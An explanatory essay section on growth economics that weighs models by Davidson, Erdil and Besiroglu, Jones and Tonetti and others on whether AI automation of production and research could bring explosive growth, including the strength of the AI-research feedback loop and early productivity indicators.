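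Output might also level off because there are only so many transformative inventions to make. The economic historian Anton Howes points out that every invention brings a limited gain. The first few hundred farms to replace ploughs with tractors may gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Growth continues only if new inventions arrive before the old gains run out. This has been true throughout history, so it doesn't by itself show that few transformative inventions are left.

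### Roodman's collapse

Roodman tested a harsher limit by adding natural resources to his model as an input to production, alongside labour, capital, skills and technology. Sunlight slowly replenishes these resources, and production uses them up.

While the economy is small, resources grow faster than people deplete them. This extra input brings the economic explosion forward by about a thousand years. But once output takes off, production uses up resources far faster than sunlight can restore them. Resources plunge, and output collapses too because every kind of production needs resources.

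The simulation shows that a model can produce a long acceleration without predicting infinite output. But it doesn't describe what has happened since 1960, because world output has grown by more than 3% a year on average. Roodman also fixed the amount of damage each unit of output does, whereas real societies can switch fuels, clean up water or use less of whatever becomes scarce, though perhaps too late. Collapse is possible in this model, but the recent slowdown is poor evidence that it is coming.

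### Limits or smaller families

A graph of a levelling population looks much the same whether people have run out of food or decided to have two children. The causes are easier to tell apart in other data.

Population growth slowed because births fell, most of all in countries where people could best afford children. Death rates fell too. If food or land had been the limit, growth would have slowed because more people died or were too poor to raise children. Scarcer food would also have taken a growing share of spending, but Davidson notes that agriculture has shrunk from a very large share of output in today's rich countries to a small one. World output per person was growing by about 3% a year when population growth peaked in the 1960s, and a shortage would have had the opposite effect.

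Limits could work less directly. Crowded cities make housing expensive, and couples may respond by having fewer children long before anyone goes hungry. In that case, birth rates should recover as the population shrinks and housing becomes cheaper. Japan's population has been falling since around 2010, but its birth rate is still far too low to keep the population stable.

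## How AI could restore the link from output to research effort

In the demographic account, growth stopped accelerating because richer societies no longer turned extra output into extra people. AI could restore the link from output to research effort without any change in family size. If AI systems could do the jobs of workers and researchers, a society could again use extra output to add labour, by building more of these systems. They would raise output and also search for new ideas.

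Davidson illustrates this with a deliberately extreme scenario, in which Google announces robots that can do any job for less than a person would cost. The labour supply is then the number of people plus robots. The number of people depends on births, but society can add robots by investing output in building them. He divides the past into two periods and adds this scenario as a third.

| Period | What extra output leads to | Is labour accumulable? | Growth of GWP |
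|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, and so more ideas | Yes | Rising |
| Since about 1880 | Richer people, with fewer children | No | Roughly constant |
| With AI workers | More AI systems, and so more ideas | Yes | Rising |

The last row is a forecast of what would follow if such AI existed. The new loop could also run much faster than the old one, because copying a trained AI system and its skills onto new computers takes much less time than raising and educating a child.

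Davidson also describes AI as a better kind of capital. If a country keeps handing out laptops, it eventually runs out of people to use them, and extra laptops add nothing. AI could replace the users as well as the laptops, so further investment would keep raising output. In many growth models, this happens once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, which means that enough capital can replace any worker, even if it takes several AI systems to do one person's job.

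### The acceleration condition with AI workers

With φ at −2.1, λ/(1−φ) is about 0.32, so growth accelerates only if the fixed share m is below that. While people do the work, m is about 0.65. If AI could replace all labour, m would fall to the share of land and other inputs that investment can't expand, such as scarce minerals. Nobody knows how large that share would be in an economy run by machines, but judging by land's share today, it might be around 0.1.

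The table shows what happens if everything that output can buy doubles. The third column holds technology constant. The fourth adds the effect of doubling research effort, which eventually improves technology by about 25%, since 2^0.32 ≈ 1.25.

| Who does the work | m | Output with the same technology | Output with better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.65 | 1.27 times | 1.59 times |
| AI, with scarce resources | 0.3 | 1.62 times | 2.03 times |
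| AI, with plentiful resources | 0.1 | 1.87 times | 2.33 times |

Growth accelerates when the last figure is above 2, because each machine then produces more than before and leaves more to invest. When people do the work, doubling the machines leaves output well short of double. With AI workers and m at 0.1, output more than doubles, even though ideas are as hard to find as ever. With m at 0.3, output only just more than doubles, so a shortage of energy or minerals could cancel the acceleration.

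Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same threshold in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They combine capital and AI workers into a single input and find that growth accelerates if a 1% increase in that input raises output by more than 0.68%, which is equivalent to m being below 0.32.

Growth can accelerate very slowly, though. If society spends a fixed share of output on research and m is 0.1, the growth rate doubles only with every 45-fold rise in output. In Roodman's fit to the historical record, it doubled with every 3.5-fold rise. At the slower pace, growth would take about ninety years to go from 3% to 6%. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't imply explosive growth (above 30% a year) soon. Growth would reach that rate soon only if the arrival of AI workers made it jump at the start.

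### Production, research or both

So far, AI has replaced people in both production and research. It might replace them in only one, with quite different results.

Suppose AI could produce all goods and services but only people could do research. Robots could build more robots, and output could grow very fast until land and other fixed inputs became scarce. After that, output would grow at the TFP growth rate divided by m. When people do the work, m is 0.65, so TFP growth of 1% a year supports growth in output per worker of about 1.5%. If m fell to 0.1, the same TFP growth would support 10%. That is much faster than any frontier country has sustained, but it is steady rather than accelerating growth, and it would fade if the number of human researchers stopped growing.

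Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic models, likewise conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, and that it would also reduce workers' share of income. They are less sure about automating research, which would speed up these changes but might not cause them alone.

The acceleration condition helps explain why. If AI could do all research but people still did all other work, output could be used to fund research effort, but m would stay at 0.65. If AI made research effort ten times larger, technology would eventually be about 2.1 times better than otherwise. That would raise output, which would fund more capital and still more research. After all these rounds, output would be nearly ten times higher. This gain would happen only once, and growth would then slow down again.

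That calculation assumes that the price of an AI researcher stays the same. If the price fell by 10% a year, the same budget would pay for more research every year, and output would eventually grow by about 10% a year. But the price can keep falling only if chips and software keep improving, which also takes research, so a realistic model has to include that research.

If AI could do both production and research, growth would accelerate until the economy hit some limit that the model leaves out.

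### How quickly AI workers could multiply

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that growth could jump above 30% a year even if technology stood still, because a society could build AI workers so quickly. In their model, labour accounts for 70% of output and capital for 30%. Labour includes both people and AI systems, and society divides its savings between AI and other capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

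cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that society saves.

The cost estimate starts from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 3 × 10²² a year. At the time of the estimate, a dollar's worth of AI hardware could perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ a year, so enough hardware to match one brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, saving a fifth of output, a normal rate for a Western country, would be enough. The result also holds with a delay of a few years between investing in AI workers and having them ready.

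The weak point is the assumed cost of $15,000 per AI worker. In this model, growth is proportional to that cost raised to the power −0.7, so if an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth would be about 6% a year instead of 30%. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain, and AI software might need far more computation than a brain does to do the same job. The $15,000 also covers only computing and electricity, not the body a robot would need to lay bricks or care for patients.

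Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments and find none decisive. They take regulation seriously, but think it would prevent explosive growth only if it were worldwide and long-lasting, which would be difficult to achieve when AI is so valuable and keeps getting cheaper to train. They also object that many counterarguments lack numbers. A sceptic may say that energy or raw materials will run short, for example, without showing that the shortage would hold growth below 30%. The criticism is fair, but a vague objection can still be correct, and their own case relies on models that nobody has tested at anything like these growth rates.

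Critics of the idea that AI could cause explosive growth usually focus on tasks that AI can't do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in a 2026 paper that these "weak links" would hold back the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly avoid this problem in their calculations by assuming AI that can replace people in nearly every task.

### The odds of explosive growth this century

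In June 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He multiplied a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time by a probability of more than one third that explosive growth would follow if it did.

The evidence for Davidson's first estimate varied widely. AI researchers in a survey put the probability of full automation by 2080 at about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was worded. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, who compared trends in computing with the power of the brain, put the probability of human-level AI by 2080 at about 70%. Davidson's earlier study of how long comparable inventions had taken gave about 15%.

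For the second estimate, he considered possible obstacles, including regulation, slow physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. He thought it less than 50% likely that any of these would keep growth below 30% a year. That rate is about three times the 9.5% a year that China's economy averaged between 1979 and 2018, when it was catching up with richer countries.

Economists were much more sceptical. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, all the respondents thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. But they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. The survey also gave them growth rates only for the 20th century and didn't mention AI, so their answers probably reflect what they expect from existing trends more than what they think AI could do.

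Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, well above Davidson's minimum. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, which mainly affects Davidson's first estimate, the chance of developing such AI by 2100. Someone who now put that chance at 90% and kept Davidson's second estimate would put the chance of explosive growth at 30% or more. AI progress is much weaker evidence about the second estimate, which concerns whether the economy could grow that fast.

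### Partial automation

Well before AI can do every job, it may be able to do part of the work in every industry. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models this stage. In the model, AI does some share of the tasks in each sector, including research. How much work it can do depends on the quality of its software and chips, and on how much society spends on computing. AI helps improve the software and chips, and it raises output, which pays for more computing.

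The strength of these loops depends on how quickly research gets harder in each field. The table gives rough values, with λ set to 1.

| Field of research | φ | λ/(1−φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | 5 |
| AI software | about 0 | about 1 |
| US economy as a whole | −2.1 | 0.32 |

The first and last rows come from Bloom and colleagues' data. For software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares growth in efficiency with growth in research inputs. The computing power needed to train an AI system of a given quality has fallen by about two thirds a year, so efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research inputs have grown at about the same rate, which gives a ratio of 1. As with the national data, the ratio is more reliable than φ itself.

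In a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, report that growth becomes explosive once AI does just 13% of the tasks in every sector. ("Explosive" here means that growth keeps accelerating, whatever its current rate.)

Rough arithmetic with the ratios in the table shows why so little might be enough. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and the amount of AI work rises by 1%. Research effort then rises by f% in every field, which eventually makes software f% better and chips 5f% better. Output rises by about 1.5f%, partly because AI does more ordinary work and partly because technology improves, so society can spend that much more on computing. Together, these gains add another 7.5f% of AI work. Each round of growth is bigger than the one before if 7.5f is more than 1, which means f is above about 13%.

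This close match with the published figure is partly luck. In the full model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, compared with about five times as much in the rough version.

Growth rises well before automation reaches the threshold. In the full model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. The first few per cent make little difference, but the effect builds up quickly because, as more tasks are automated, each round of feedback gets closer in size to the one before.

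Davidson and colleagues also simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. In the simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. In the rough version, automating all software research is enough to bring the feedback exactly to the threshold, and automating 5% of the other tasks pushes it well over.

The 13% threshold depends heavily on chips, which supply two thirds of the feedback in the rough version. It would rise to about 20% if chip research became half as rewarding, and to about 40% if chips stopped improving altogether. Engineers can't keep shrinking transistors forever, so the historical ratio of 5 may be too high for the future.

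The model also assumes that a shortage of work on one task never holds back the others much. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and that bottlenecks could make AI's contribution trail off, unless AI took over new tasks quickly enough. They add that an economy only just above the threshold might take many decades to explode. The result is useful for showing that the loops strengthen one another and that chips matter most, but 13% is too low to treat as a forecast. (One of the four, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, though he did this research at the University of Virginia.)

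### How strong the software loop was in 2026

The software loop could be the first to speed up, since better software needs no new factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that are good at AI research would add to the research workforce, which would build better systems that add still more to the workforce. Limits on data or on computing power for experiments could slow it down.

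Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, gives rough odds in *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* that each loop could keep progress accelerating on its own once AI does the research. These odds, which are judgements rather than measurements, are about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the software loop directly. They asked whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. It would if the product of three numbers were more than 1.

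The first number is the return to research, the ratio of about 1 in the table above. The second is how much AI improves when software becomes more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and get 6.5, meaning that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises the productivity of AI research. For the product of the three to exceed 1, this third number must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

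Nobody has measured the third number properly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

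4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. To reach the threshold of 15%, their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

Even 9% is probably too high, because people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, respondents reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. A 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. AI research also depends on experiments that take a lot of computing power, so an engineer who writes code four times as fast doesn't make the whole laboratory four times as productive.

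The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho that it improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. That would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the estimate of 9%. On the other hand, the 6.5 figure may be too high. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many software improvements work best in very large training runs, so better software may achieve less if computing power stops growing.

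Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. That is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although a different estimate of software progress could reverse it. Even below the threshold, the loop amplifies any other boost to AI research. At 9% per point, the product is about 0.56, so the boost's total effect, including all later rounds of feedback, is about 2.3 times its direct effect.

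Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures that AI companies have published about their own research. Anthropic says its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared decisions by AI and by human researchers, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures how much AI the company used, and the share could have started near zero. All of these are companies' reports about their own products, and none gives the share of research progress due to AI.

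Faster progress wouldn't prove that AI self-improvement had become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback loop with the rate at which research gets harder. Research can speed up for other reasons, such as better-funded laboratories, without strengthening the feedback. The loop can also cross the threshold for self-sustaining improvement before anyone notices faster progress, then fall back below it as research gets harder. If laboratories use one another's improvements, the industry can pass the threshold even when no single laboratory would on its own.

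Most of these models add AI researchers together as if enough weak ones could match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. More efficient software increases only the amount of work, so it might produce vast amounts of routine research while the hardest problems still depended on people.

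### From AI research to world output

AI could get rapidly better at AI research without much effect on GWP. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably improve fastest at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

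More economic output is already going into AI research, but mostly because investors expect large profits later. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown slightly faster, but outside investment still funds most of the laboratories' spending.

AI spending can't grow faster than the economy for long. If the world spent 1% of its output on AI and tripled that amount each year, spending would exceed all of today's output within five years. Long before that, AI spending could grow no faster than output, although cheaper chips could let the same money buy more computing. To keep research effort growing quickly, AI would then have to raise output across the whole economy, including in the many firms where it has so far made no difference.

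## What the rival explanations imply for growth with AI

If falling births alone ended the acceleration, AI workers could restart it. The other explanations involve different obstacles, and abundant, cheap cognitive labor would remove only some of them.

### If ideas are too hard to find

Suppose research had become so difficult by 1900 that even a population growing with output couldn't have kept growth accelerating. In 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out whether AI researchers would overcome this. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, who found that inventors were getting older, and Charles, the growth theorist.) In one of their examples, people make all the goods and AI does all the research. Output is technology times labour, and technology improves according to

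dA/dt = K·A^φ

where K is the stock of machines, which society builds out of its output. Machines have replaced researchers in the equation, so extra output buys extra research. If φ is above 0, technology and machines speed each other up until output becomes infinite. If φ is exactly 0, growth is steady, and if it is negative, growth slows down. The threshold given earlier was lower, at about −0.5, because that calculation let capital help to make goods. Here labour makes them alone, so the fixed share m is 1.

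With φ at −2.1, AI researchers therefore bring only a temporary rise. Suppose that they lift growth to 10% a year at first, that the population stays constant, and that the number of research machines grows in step with output. Growth after t years is then

0.10 / (1 + 2.1 × 0.10 × t)

which gives about 3% after ten years and less than 1% after fifty. Income would be 1.7 times its starting level after a decade and 3.2 times after fifty years. Steady growth of 2% a year would have multiplied it by 2.7 over the same fifty years, so even a spectacular start makes little difference by the end.

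AI might also change φ. Research may have become harder because people take longer to learn what others already know. An AI system that can absorb far more of the literature would avoid much of that problem, but not if the difficulty is that the easiest discoveries are gone. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and write that better fishermen "would not change what is in the pond". Economists don't know how much of the decline in research productivity comes from each cause.

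They also describe a problem with incentives. Suppose an invention needs one step that machines can do and another that only people can do. If AI makes the first step almost instant, each new product is soon replaced by a better one, so firms have less reason to pay for the human step. In the extreme case, they have no reason to pay for it, and growth fades.

But AI may also make the goods. Output then depends on machines and technology alone, and the growth rate rises with the level of technology, because each machine produces more output to invest. Growth can be slow at first. Suppose every $300 of machines makes $100 of output a year, society invests a fifth of output, machines lose 5% of their value a year, and technology improves by 1% a year. Growth is then about 2.7%. Seventy years later, technology has doubled and growth is about 9%.

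If AI does the research too, growth accelerates much sooner, and when land and minerals account for only a small share of output, no realistic φ is low enough to prevent the acceleration. Diminishing returns are therefore a good reason to doubt that automating research alone could cause a growth explosion, but only a weak reason to doubt that automating everything could.

### If some tasks stay slow

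Baumol's effect, in which slow sectors take up a growing share of spending, has so far reduced productivity growth by only a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but it could matter much more with AI. If AI made some work almost free, the work it couldn't do would limit how much the economy produced. Aghion and colleagues think these tasks, which are essential but hard to improve, are likely to constrain growth.

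The usual model treats output as an average of many tasks that gives most weight to the scarcest. Suppose there are ten tasks, each done by a team of ten workers that produces 10 units. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the teams' production, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. Output is initially 10.

If nine of the ten tasks now become infinitely productive, nine of the fractions become zero. The average falls from 1/10 to 1/100, so the economy's output rises only tenfold, from 10 to 100.

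Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If the tasks that become infinitely productive currently account for a share s of the economy's costs, output is multiplied by

[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table applies it to the 90% case and to their examples of software and cognitive work, which they define roughly as anything a remote worker could do on a computer.

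| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1% gain | 2% gain | 6% gain |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 18% gain | 50% gain | 3.4 times |
| 90% of all tasks | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. If σ were 1, the gain from any of these would be infinite, so the size of the gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti cite Alwyn Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, but other estimates are close to 1. None of these estimates directly measures σ, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than it is within a fixed set of tasks.

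The formula also leaves the displaced workers idle, which in the ten-team example means 90 people. If they could all join the last team, it would produce 100 units instead of 10, and output would be 100 times its original level instead of 10 times. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Automating all cognitive work would raise output by about 48% instead of 18% if office workers were equally good at everything else. They aren't, so the true gain is probably somewhere in between. But a 27-fold gain spread over thirty years is growth of nearly 12% a year, so an economy with permanent bottlenecks could still grow very fast for a generation.

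### How quickly the remaining tasks run out

In this model, the last tasks to be automated matter most. Suppose σ is 0.5, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, and machines are so productive that automated tasks never limit output. Output is then proportional to 1/(1 − β)², where β is the share of tasks that machines do. If AI automates another 1% of all tasks each year, growth is 2% a year at the start, 4% when machines do half the tasks, and 20% when they do nine tenths.

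Erdil and Besiroglu found the same pattern and consider slow automation one of the better arguments against explosive growth. They still think slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

Growth doesn't rise if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1%, the same economy grows by a steady 2% a year, even as people do a shrinking share of the work. This could be what has happened since 1950. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks still done by people fell from 67% in 1950 to 45% in 1975, 28% in 2000 and 19% in 2023, a decline of between 1.6% and 1.9% a year in each period.

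Those figures come from ChatGPT, which listed tasks that people did in the past and estimated when machines took over each one. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". They calculate from it that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs, and that if automation had stopped in 1950, 87% of later TFP growth would have been lost. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap between machines and people would shrink to 0.1 points. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti's work is still a preliminary draft, and the broad claim that automation contributed a lot is safer than any of the percentages.

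Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with φ at −2 and σ at 0.3. In one version, machines keep improving at their historical pace. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to just 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060.

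In both versions, the outcome depends on whether people remain essential to some tasks. If machines can never do 3% of all tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. In the slower version, nobody could tell for about 75 years whether this would happen, because the paths look the same until only the last tasks remain to be automated.

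The faster version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, but US output per hour has grown by only 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, so the economy is already behind that path. The slower version's assumption that the population grows by 1% a year is a little too optimistic. Its feedback loop isn't quite strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, so long-run growth is 19 times population growth, or 19% a year, and takes a very long time to reach. Long-run growth would be 7.6% if the population grew by 0.4% a year, the average the United Nations projects up to the 2080s, and growth would eventually fade if the population stayed constant.

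Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth won't speed up much until the vast majority of weak links are removed. In the published version, he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers. This seems right, and much of the remaining dispute is about how soon AI could do the last tasks. Weak links only delay a growth explosion if people are needed just until robots become good enough, but they prevent one if customers insist on a human nurse or teacher.

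The same point explains why the estimate in which growth takes off with AI doing just 13% of tasks is so much more optimistic, since its model largely omits bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is exactly 1, output can become infinite even if people still do some of the work. For that to happen with φ at −2.1, machines would need to do about three quarters of the tasks in both production and research. If σ is below 1, they would need to do essentially all of them.

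### If energy, materials or rules are the limit

Some bottlenecks would remain even if AI could do every job. Aghion and colleagues note that computers had become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations had become only modestly more efficient. Physical laws limit how much work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, and AI cannot change those laws. Computing is a discouraging precedent, since decades of extraordinary progress did not make the economy grow faster.

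AI could still find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. Computers now need roughly ten trillion times less energy per calculation than the first electronic ones did. Savings that large are much harder to imagine for most physical goods, because a calculation has no minimum size, while a house has to be big enough to live in and steel has to get hot enough to melt.

Rules and construction times limit growth in a different way. Suppose a power station takes two years to design, four to approve and six to build. An AI system that designs it instantly shortens the project from twelve years to ten. The project would get much shorter only if governments approved it faster and robots built it faster. If J. Storrs Hall is right that regulation and expensive energy caused much of the slowdown after 1973, AI that speeds up thinking would help only if it led to cheaper power or quicker permits.

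### If growth came in steps or is levelling off

If history moved in steps, AI could cause another one, but we can't tell from past growth when it would come or how large it would be. Davidson reports that, in the data Roodman used, world output growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the third had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30% a year in the 1940s.

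Davidson argues from such patterns that, because growth has risen greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, it would be strange to rule out another rise. He calls this argument the "ignorance story", and it gives no information about AI in particular.

Philippon's additive pattern also allows for occasional jumps in the amount that TFP gains each year. In his account, that amount roughly tripled in the 1930s. If AI tripled it again, TFP growth would rise from about 0.8% to 2.4% a year. But TFP would double in about 42 years, and by then the same yearly gain would amount to growth of only 1.2%. Sustained acceleration would require further jumps.

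Models that level off assume different limits have been reached. Kapitsa's ceiling comes from the time people take to live and have children, so it wouldn't apply to AI workers that factories can build in months. If the world is instead running out of transformative inventions, AI would find the remaining ones sooner and bring the end of rapid growth closer. Acceleration wouldn't return, though people could still become a good deal richer before growth fades.

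### Early signs in the statistics

An economy heading for explosive growth should show signs of it beforehand. Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for such signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, treating growth above 20% a year as a singularity. He reasoned that if machines could easily replace workers, owners of capital would receive a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of capital. In one simulation, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year roughly when capital's share of income passes 80%.

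| Test | Nordhaus's finding |
|---|---|
| Do people spend more of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest? | No, slightly less |
| Can capital easily replace labour? | Unclear, with estimates close to the threshold of 1 |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Is the capital stock growing ever faster than output? | No |
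| Is information technology a rising share of capital? | Yes, but more than a century from dominating |
| Is there hidden progress that speeds up industries outside computing? | No |

So five tests, including the unclear one, gave no support for a singularity, and two were positive but showed very slow change. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

The tests are better at showing that an acceleration hadn't started than at ruling out a later one. Trends from the decades before capable AI are weak evidence of what such AI would do. Capital's share of income is also a less reliable sign of acceleration than it seems, because in Jones and Tonetti's main simulation of the computer-like economy, growth explodes while that share stays close to 36%.

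Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month with 12 indicators for the United States. It drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could eventually fall if machines became productive enough. The researchers model how each indicator normally varied up to 2019 and simulate what it might have done since. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one above 95% as strong evidence.

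On 1 July 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence: capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four gave mild evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, the share of computing in business equipment, and the share of software within software and research. Six were neutral, including growth in output, TFP and output per hour.

That is more than chance would normally produce, since only two or three of 12 independent indicators should exceed the 80% mark. But these indicators overlap, and both of the strong ones were rising long before generative AI. The method compares recent readings with the 2010 level, so it counts an old upward trend as evidence. The lab itself sees "no decisive evidence of transformation".

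Some economists see a change in more recent productivity figures. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). Government statisticians had just revised the number of jobs added that year from 584,000 down to 181,000, while output kept growing. Later official data put productivity growth in 2025 at 2.3%. Even 2.7% would only match the average from 1947 to 1973.

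AI can't yet explain much of the improvement. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers used generative AI in 4.1% of working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI let workers do a third more in those hours, the extra use would have raised output by about half a per cent. The gain could be larger if a few heavy users became far more productive, but most people used AI for small tasks such as drafting text and looking things up.

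Investment has changed much more than productivity. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and were forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and they use the spending to estimate the productivity boom that would justify it. This is a useful way to measure what investors expect, but it is weaker evidence of what will happen, because companies that rush to build before their rivals can easily build too much.

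### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary unusually widely. Jones and Tonetti cite two made in 2024 for the following decade. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of his assumptions, expected 0.7. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1% higher than without AI by Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's.

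At the other extreme, Bayesian Investor, a blogger who attended one of Jones's talks, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen sooner. He gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040, somewhat above the figure in the March draft.

| Forecast | Expected growth |
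|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year extra TFP growth over a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra TFP growth over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, machines improve as before | 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | 9.6% a year in 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of more than 30% a year this century |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% a year by 2040 |

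The first two forecasts cover ten years and Erdil and Besiroglu's covers most of a century, so Acemoglu could be right about the next decade and Erdil and Besiroglu about 2090. But the forecasts for 2040 conflict, and the next few years of data should help show which is more accurate. To reach 30% by 2040, growth would have to rise much more steeply than it has in any statistics so far. It would also have to extend to construction, transport and care, because no economy could grow that fast on software alone.

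The table compares what each explanation of the slowdown predicts.

| Explanation | What AI must do | Predicted growth path | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling births broke the loop | Replace people in production and research, with more AI built as output grows | Acceleration resumes until land, energy or another fixed input runs short | AI does most work and research effort soars, but growth doesn't rise |
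| Ideas became too hard to find | Make goods as well as do research, or make discovery itself easier | A temporary rise if people still make the goods | Growth keeps accelerating for decades when AI has automated only research |
| Slow-improving tasks hold growth down | Take over nearly all the remaining tasks | A slow rise that steepens near the end, or a return to slow growth if some tasks always need people | Very fast, sustained growth while people still do a large share of essential work |
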